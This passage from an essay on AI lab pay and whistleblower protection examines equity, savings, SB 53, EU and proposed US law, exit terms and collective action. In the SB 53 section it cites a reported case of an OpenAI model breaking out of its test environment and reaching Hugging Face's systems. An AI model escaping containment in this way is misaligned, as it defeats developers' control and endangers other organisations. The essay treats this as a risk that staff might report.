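| All in shares, vesting over two years | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | 1.6 |
| All in cash | $3 million | none | 1.0 |
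| Four-year vesting, with 80% of unvested shares pledged to charity | $1.5 million | $500,000 for the engineer | 1.3 |

Lower pay would discourage some people who care mainly about money, but it would not make refusal easier for those who join. If pay is halved, the engineer's savings and unvested shares both halve, so the ratio between them stays the same and the savings would last half as long. The employer would also lose talented people to better-paying rivals, including some who would have objected to unsafe work. The case for lower pay therefore depends on how many uncommitted applicants it keeps out, which remains uncertain after the field trials.

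Replacing half the shares with cash reduces the multiple to 1.6 and gives new staff money they can use before any equity vests. But paying an extra $500,000 in cash to each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would cost $2.65 billion a year. Staff would also gain less if the shares rose, and some might spend the money on a larger mortgage.

Faster vesting achieves the same multiple without costing the company cash. But it also makes employees harder to keep, since a rival could hire the engineer by replacing $1.5 million of lost shares instead of $2.5 million. A lab worried about losing its best researchers might not accept this for everyone, but it could for its safety teams, where the freedom to object matters most.

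Neither faster vesting nor a mixture of cash and shares removes the worker's interest in a high share price. Suppose a safety evaluator holds $5 million in shares, and reporting a failed test would delay a launch and reduce the price by 5%. An honest report would cost the evaluator $250,000, even if every share had vested and no manager retaliated. The study linking employee stock options to fewer whistleblowing allegations is circumstantial evidence, but it gives a lab some reason to take this conflict of interest seriously.

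A lab could pay safety staff in cash, or put the same value into a fund that tracks the whole stock market. There is a precedent in banking, where the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires banks to pay risk and compliance staff independently of the results of the business they oversee. The lab should fix the amount in advance or have its directors set it, because a manager who decides the bonus can punish an objector by cutting it.

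The main drawback is that safety staff would earn less than their colleagues whenever the shares did well. At Anthropic the difference could have been millions of dollars, enough to tempt some people to move from testing models to building them. The company would also have to decide who counts as safety staff, because an engineer who runs the final checks before a launch may matter as much as anyone on the safety team. Existing staff would need to exchange the shares they already hold, or the conflict would last for years.

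People who pledge to give away their equity gain less personally from staying at a company, even if its pay policy doesn't change. Mills reports that Amodei has repeatedly pledged to donate 80% of his wealth. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) puts that wealth above $25 billion, so he would still have about $5 billion after the donation.

For ordinary staff, the effect of a pledge depends on which money they promise. If the engineer pledges 80% of the unvested shares, the multiple falls to 1.3. If they also pledge 80% of their savings, it returns to 2.7, because they have only $300,000 left and still stand to gain $500,000. Someone who wants a pledge to make refusal easier should therefore set aside enough to live on first, though they would still have a charitable reason to stay.

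A legally binding pledge is better evidence of commitment than an interview answer because it is expensive to fake. But this holds only while pledges are voluntary. If a lab began to prefer candidates who made them, people would pledge to get the job, and those with family money would find it easiest.

### Hiring only people who are already rich

If financial security makes refusal more likely, a lab could be tempted to recruit people who already have it. This would exclude graduates with debts, people who support their parents and most researchers from poorer countries. Few people have the skills for AI safety work, so a lab that turned these candidates away might have to leave important tests undone. Staff with similar backgrounds may also overlook the same dangers. Wealth doesn't guarantee courage either, as the silence of rich American cabinet members suggests.

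A lab can narrow the range of people it hires in this way without meaning to. Low pay favours people who can rely on savings or a partner's income, and an interview that rewards $4,000 of coaching favours people who can afford it.

It would be fairer to make people secure after hiring them. A new engineer who takes home $16,000 a month and spends $10,000 needs fifteen months to save $90,000, enough for a nine-month job search. A joining payment that left them $90,000 after tax would give them the same protection on the first day. Employers often require staff to repay a joining bonus if they leave within a year or so, which would remove that protection. Without that condition, a few people would take the money and leave for bad reasons, but the loss would be small next to the grants that labs already make.

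### What candidates can do

A candidate who might one day have to refuse can start preparing before accepting the job. The first task is to decide how much to save for a period without work, and to keep it in cash or something similarly safe instead of the employer's shares. One group of whistleblowers took just over a year on average to start a new job, so a year's spending is a sensible target. Living well below one's pay makes it easier to reach. Someone on a work visa also needs a plan for finding another sponsor.

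It also helps to write down, before the shares are worth anything, what would be a reason to leave. "If the company releases a model that failed its own safety test" is harder to explain away than "if the company becomes reckless," because a person can keep revising what counts as reckless. A friend outside the company can keep a copy and ask about it once a year.

However, specific conditions can miss a gradual change. Coxon objected mainly to where Anthropic was heading, so he could not have decided to leave from a list of broken promises. Employees can handle such cases better by asking themselves each year whether they would take the job today, knowing what they now know. New evidence may be a good reason to revise the conditions, but the employee should be able to explain the revision to someone who owns none of the stock.

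The best time to ask about exit terms is before signing, while candidates can still choose another employer. They can ask to see the standard exit agreement and ask whether refusing to sign it would affect vested shares. Even an employer that won't negotiate can answer. Candidates can also ask interviewers a version of Anthropic's question about moral quandaries: when did an employee's objection last change a decision, and does that person still work there? An interviewer who can't think of an example may just be new, but it is a warning if two or three interviewers can't.

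Turning down an offer can put pressure on a lab. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He said in 2024 that after this has happened five times, the other company "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing. That is his own account of his company's influence, but anyone with two offers can do the same. A candidate who rejects Anthropic over safety can tell it why, and they need no savings to do so because they have another job waiting.

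## Protecting staff who refuse

Employees who refuse have more to lose than candidates who turn down an offer. Employers, lawmakers and colleagues can make their losses smaller or less likely, but several of the usual measures help only one of the two workers in the earlier example. Worker A has $60,000 in savings and no unvested equity, while worker B has $2 million in savings and $6 million unvested.

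| Protection | Cost it reduces | Help for worker A | Help for worker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation | Chance of losing the job | Some | Some |
| Court order to keep the job during a case | Time without pay or vesting | Large | Large |
| Back pay after winning a case | Lost salary | Large, but late | Small, unless it includes equity |
| Legal defence grant | Lawyers' fees | Large | Small |
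| Severance or notice pay | Time without pay | Large | Small |
| Continued vesting | Lost unvested equity | None | Large |
| Acting in a large group | Chance of losing the job | Large | Large |

### California's SB 53

California has had a whistleblower law for frontier labs since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. In late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Staff elsewhere may have to find out how much computing power their company used to train a model before they know which rights they have.

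Any employee can report a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53 itself. But if a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees" who report it, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a court could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. SB 53 does not protect contractors, although labs often use them to test models. The California Legislature removed them from the bill before passing it.

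The danger must also come from a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

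*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. An engineer who had foreseen this and warned about it might have had no protection, even as a covered employee, because a break-in at one company would probably not kill 50 people or cost $1 billion.

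The engineer would do better to check whether the company has broken its own safety commitments. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false statements about it. If the company had promised an isolated test environment in its framework but not built one, any employee could report the violation.

The law protects workers who report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not those who report to a newspaper. A worker who alleges retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

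A judge can also make a temporary order before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the order keeps the worker in the job, A still has a salary and B's equity keeps vesting. The salary is worth more to A than a larger sum two years later, because A's savings would last only six months.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. That would not deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a lawsuit by the worker is a bigger threat. Nobody outside the government knows how many people have used the new protections, because the Attorney General's annual reports on staff disclosures don't start until January 2027.

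### The European rules

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 is broader than SB 53. It protects contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the act, starting on 2 August 2026. The directive also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, which matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI.

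Europeans can go public and keep their protection if they reported the breach to an authority and it took no appropriate action, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. If a worker suffers harm at work after reporting a breach, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

The directive sets no minimum number of deaths. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the engineer who foresaw the break-out could argue that the company was failing to do so. But the directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, and many frontier lab researchers work in California or London. A researcher in San Francisco might be able to use the EU AI Office's own channel for reports about AI companies, but would probably need American law to prevent a dismissal.

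### The American bill

The U.S. Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect AI workers across the United States, but it was still a proposal in autumn 2026. Senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025 and sent it to a committee. BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, had recorded no further action by May 2026. In June, two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Congress was apparently still working on that bill on 6 October, the date of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Workers cannot count on these protections unless a final law includes them.

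The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors, and it is not limited to frontier labs. According to Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, these workers could report any violation of federal law in AI work, security lapses that might let someone steal a model, and a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Gantt's example is a model that contributes to psychotic episodes in some users, which would probably fall short of SB 53's threshold but would count under the bill.

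Under the bill, a worker who won a case could get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but warn that courts may not count unvested equity as back pay, so they want it to name equity explicitly. They cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash half, double back pay would equal about one year's full pay for each year out of work. That amount would solve A's problem if it came in time, but it would replace only a small part of B's $6 million.

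They also want it to cover immigration status. If an employer withdrew a worker's visa sponsorship in retaliation, the government would let the worker stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. The protection would begin when the worker filed a credible complaint, because a victory in court would come long after the usual 60-day grace period had ended.

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is another weakness, because a worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. Gitau and colleagues expect employers to cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. Outside researchers could have no protection. A lab might invite an independent organisation to test a model without paying it, then cut off its access after an awkward finding.

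Congress could also weaken California's protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws. A coalition had already argued, in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), that overriding state laws would remove important protections for AI whistleblowers. California's general whistleblower law would probably survive because it isn't about AI, but staff would have fewer violations to report if SB 53's safety rules no longer applied.

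Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. It could protect an Anthropic evaluator who reported that the company had misled investors about a failed safety test. OpenAI has not listed, so the Act generally doesn't protect its staff.

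### Reporting a danger and refusing to work on it

These laws mostly protect people who pass on information. The bill before the U.S. Congress covers those who report a problem or take part in an investigation. It may therefore protect an engineer from being fired for telling the Attorney General that a training run is dangerous, but not for then refusing to work on it.

Employees who refuse work have more legal protection when the work is illegal. California already forbids employers to punish an employee for refusing to take part in a violation of the law, and Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to do the same. Neither protection would help an engineer who thinks it is wrong to train a more powerful model, because training one is lawful. In a 2024 open letter quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar complaint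 about the protections for people who report concerns: "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity".

One exception is religious belief, which American employers must try to accommodate unless doing so would substantially burden the business. Federal guidelines extend this to moral convictions held as strongly as traditional religious beliefs. A lifelong pacifist might therefore have a right to ask for a transfer away from a targeting contract. An engineer who believes there's a 20% chance of catastrophe would have more difficulty, because a court could treat that belief as a prediction about technology rather than a moral conviction.

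Employers have a reasonable argument for keeping the exception narrow. They pay people to do a job, and a general right to decline lawful work would let anyone avoid a dull assignment by calling it immoral. A more limited right would meet most of this objection. Staff could ask for a transfer on moral grounds without losing pay or vesting, and the company could refuse only if it had no other suitable work. A lab with 5,000 employees could usually find some. But a transfer doesn't help people who object to everything the company is trying to do, who would need good terms for leaving most of all.

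### Better exit terms

Two of the bill's sponsors argue that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI workers from approaching the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). Under SB 53, companies may not make contracts that stop covered employees from giving protected information to the authorities. That rule doesn't prevent a lab from paying someone to stop criticising it in public.

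Making a non-disclosure agreement unenforceable is often not enough to protect staff. A government report from March 2026 found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know this. Sayidali and colleagues, who cite the report, recommend copying a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule under which a company breaks the law merely by imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the SEC. One penalty under this rule reached $18 million. Such a rule helps people with few savings most, since they can least afford a lawyer to tell them that an agreement is unenforceable.

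The strongest protection for vested equity is a clause in the share plan itself, since a company can more easily change a policy or forget a promise made by email. The clause should bar the company from cancelling vested shares because of anything a former employee says, and should give critics the same access to share sales as everyone else.

Option holders also need more than the usual three months after leaving to pay for their shares. Extending the deadline to several years costs a company little, and employees who leave don't have to choose between losing their options and borrowing heavily. However, the longer wait can change how the government taxes the options.

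Notice pay and severance help A more than B. Three months' notice pay at $10,000 a month after tax would exactly cover the $30,000 that A lacks for a nine-month job search, but it would make little difference to B. American employers generally don't have to give an individual any notice, while British law guarantees employees with at least two years' service one week's notice for each year worked, up to twelve weeks.

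Since 1935, French journalists have been able to resign with severance pay if a marked change in their newspaper's character or outlook harms their honour, reputation or moral interests. They receive at least a month's salary for each year of service up to fifteen years, and an arbitration committee sets the amount for those who have served longer. A lab could offer something similar to staff who leave after it abandons a published safety commitment. The French rule works partly because outsiders can read the newspaper and see whether it has changed. Outsiders can also compare two versions of a lab's safety framework, but they can't easily check whether the lab has become reckless in private.

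### What continued vesting would cost

Cash severance does little for people with large share grants, so a lab might also let their shares continue to vest after they leave. The engineer in the earlier example has $1.5 million in savings and, just after a new grant, $2.5 million in unvested shares, of which $1 million would vest over the next year. If the company let anyone who resigned on stated safety grounds keep vesting for that year, the engineer could resign on those grounds and still receive the $1 million in shares.

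The engineer would then have $2.5 million after resigning instead of $1.5 million, so staying until everything vested would be worth 1.6 times as much as leaving, down from 2.7. Paying half the grant in cash from the start would narrow the gap by about as much, but with this approach the company would pay only when someone left.

If ten such engineers left over safety each year, the shares would cost $10 million. But in a company of 5,300 people, perhaps 530 leave in an ordinary year for various reasons. If all of them had similar grants and wrote a paragraph about safety in their resignation letters, the cost would be $530 million. Even an engineer who was moving to a rival for higher pay would have a strong financial incentive to write that paragraph.

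The company could reduce this abuse by requiring a written objection before the resignation and ending the vesting if the person joined another frontier lab. An outside panel could judge claims that were still disputed, because a company would rarely agree that its own work was dangerous. The panel could decide whether the objection was sincere without deciding whether it was correct.

Managers could also abuse the scheme to ease out awkward colleagues, and the lab might lose the people most likely to object to its next mistake. The payments should never depend on silence, and staff who object but stay should be no worse off than those who leave. Even then, someone whose shares were still vesting would lose money if their public warning reduced the share price. A lab that wanted leavers to speak freely would pay the same amount in cash instead.

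### Lawyers, grants and rewards

Outside organisations mainly help with legal costs. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that directs AI workers to lawyers who work for free and to funds that pay part of a whistleblower's costs. It also runs a service that lets staff anonymously ask independent experts about a concern without revealing confidential information. Someone who isn't sure whether a test result is alarming could use it before risking anything.

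The defence funds choose their own cases and decide how much to give, so a worker can't count on a grant when working out how long their savings would last. A fund may also close. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* described a fund that gave grants and free advice, prioritising cases about frontier AI, and listed it as inactive in April 2026. The entry could be out of date, but a worker should ask whether a fund is still taking cases before relying on it. AIWI doesn't publish how much the funds have paid in total or to how many people, so their effect on AI workers is unknown.

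A fund could be much more useful if it promised help in advance. If it guaranteed the first $20,000 of legal advice to any lab employee with a plausible concern, A could talk to a lawyer without spending two months of living expenses. Covering 100 people would cost $2 million, less than one engineer's unvested shares were worth in the earlier example.

Grants for people leaving labs replace lost income. Charitable funders already pay some people to move into AI safety research, but applicants usually need a research plan that the funder likes, so someone who wants to resign and teach mathematics would be unlikely to get a grant. For most people, a job at an independent evaluator or a university is better than a grant because it provides colleagues and a continuing salary.

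Rewards could pay far more than grants, but only for information that leads to a penalty. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. *The Mouth of Truth*, by Bishara, Callahan and Dworkin, mentions a whistleblower who received $104 million from the IRS in 2012. It warns, however, that the authorities often deny rewards for reasons that conflict with lawmakers' intent.

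If California paid whistleblowers the same share of SB 53's maximum penalty, which is $1 million per violation, they would receive between $100,000 and $300,000. The smaller sum would cover ten months of A's expenses, and the larger would replace 5% of B's unvested equity. A reward large enough to tempt B would require much larger fines and would also tempt people with weak evidence.

Engineers who decline lawful work would still receive nothing, because their refusal doesn't lead to a fine.

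### Acting together

Joining with colleagues costs almost nothing and can protect people whose objection has no legal backing. "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development, had more than 1,300 signatories. If managers were willing to dismiss five people over a letter, each signatory's chance of losing their job would be one in two with ten signatories, but about one in 260 with 1,300. B's expected loss of unvested equity would fall from $3 million to about $23,000, and A's risk of running out of money would also be about one in 260.

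The letter was a mild form of refusal, though, because it asked for a change in policy and the signatories kept working. Within two months, several AI company chief executives were calling for a slowdown themselves, so signing probably annoyed managers less than a letter accusing a particular lab of breaking its promises would have. Acting in a large group also protects organisers less than ordinary signatories, as Daniel Motaung's dismissal by Sama showed.

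The first people to sign take the greatest risk, because they can't know whether others will follow. Organisers can avoid this by keeping names secret until an agreed number have signed. An engineer could promise to decline work on a project if 50 of its 80 staff did the same, and nobody would learn of the promise if only 12 agreed. To keep the list safe, a lawyer or a trusted outsider should hold it rather than a colleague with a company laptop.

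Bishara and colleagues trace American legal protection for union activity to laws of 1926 and 1935. The 1935 law also protects employees without a union who act together over pay and working conditions, but it excludes supervisors, who include many senior researchers. It also may not protect safety objections, since a protest about what a model might do to the public isn't clearly about working conditions. A petition against punishing colleagues who raise safety concerns would have a stronger claim to protection.

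A union contract can give staff more protection, because it usually allows dismissal only for a good reason. But arbitrators often expect workers to follow an order first and complain afterwards, unless the order is illegal or would put them in danger. A union at a lab would therefore need to negotiate an explicit right to refuse work on moral grounds.

Strike funds help people with little saved, and richer colleagues could pay for them. Covering A's $30,000 shortfall would take 1.5% of B's savings. Such a gift needs no new law or permission from the company. But B would have to care enough to pay for A's refusal, and many people in B's position may prefer not to think about the subject.

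### What employers object to

Companies have good reasons to restrict some disclosures. A rival could use details of a training method, and a criminal could use a description of how a model helped someone make a pathogen. Gantt accepts that whistleblower laws have to balance public warnings against legitimate trade secrets.

Limiting who may receive the information avoids much of the conflict between reporting a danger and keeping sensitive details secret. SB 53 protects reports to officials and responsible colleagues, and exempts those reports from the state's public records law. A report that a company skipped a dangerous-capability test also doesn't need to include the test questions. The conflict is harder to avoid when somebody goes to the press, because the evidence that would convince readers may be what should stay secret. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when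 official channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent, but they would exclude classified information.

Employers also worry that employees who are about to lose their jobs for something else will raise a safety concern to protect themselves. This becomes more tempting if the law presumes that any punishment soon after a report is retaliation. California already has such a rule for the first 90 days after a report, and Gitau and colleagues want to add it to the federal bill. A few bad employees might keep their jobs a little longer, but the employer can rebut the presumption, and a manager who recorded months of poor work before the report should be able to do so.

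Without the presumption, workers may have no way to prove what happened. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the decision had nothing to do with her concerns. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can her former colleagues, who have to decide whether to speak up themselves.

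### What protection changes about blame

Better protection weakens the claim that workers without financial security cannot fairly be blamed for not refusing. If A knows that a safety report is false, works where the law protects disclosure, and has a free lawyer and three months' notice pay, lack of money is a much weaker excuse for staying silent. The public could reasonably expect A to tell the Attorney General, even though A has far less money than B.

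However, a law removes A's excuse only if A has heard of it and compensation would arrive in time for A to keep the flat. Most retaliation complaints to the US government fail, so it would be harsh to treat having a legal remedy as equivalent to having savings. An employer that has made objecting expensive for its staff also has little standing to blame them for keeping quiet.

If A thinks it is wrong to build a lawful but dangerous model, A's excuse for staying is nearly as strong as it was before these laws existed. B can live for years without a salary, so B has never needed the laws in order to refuse such work.
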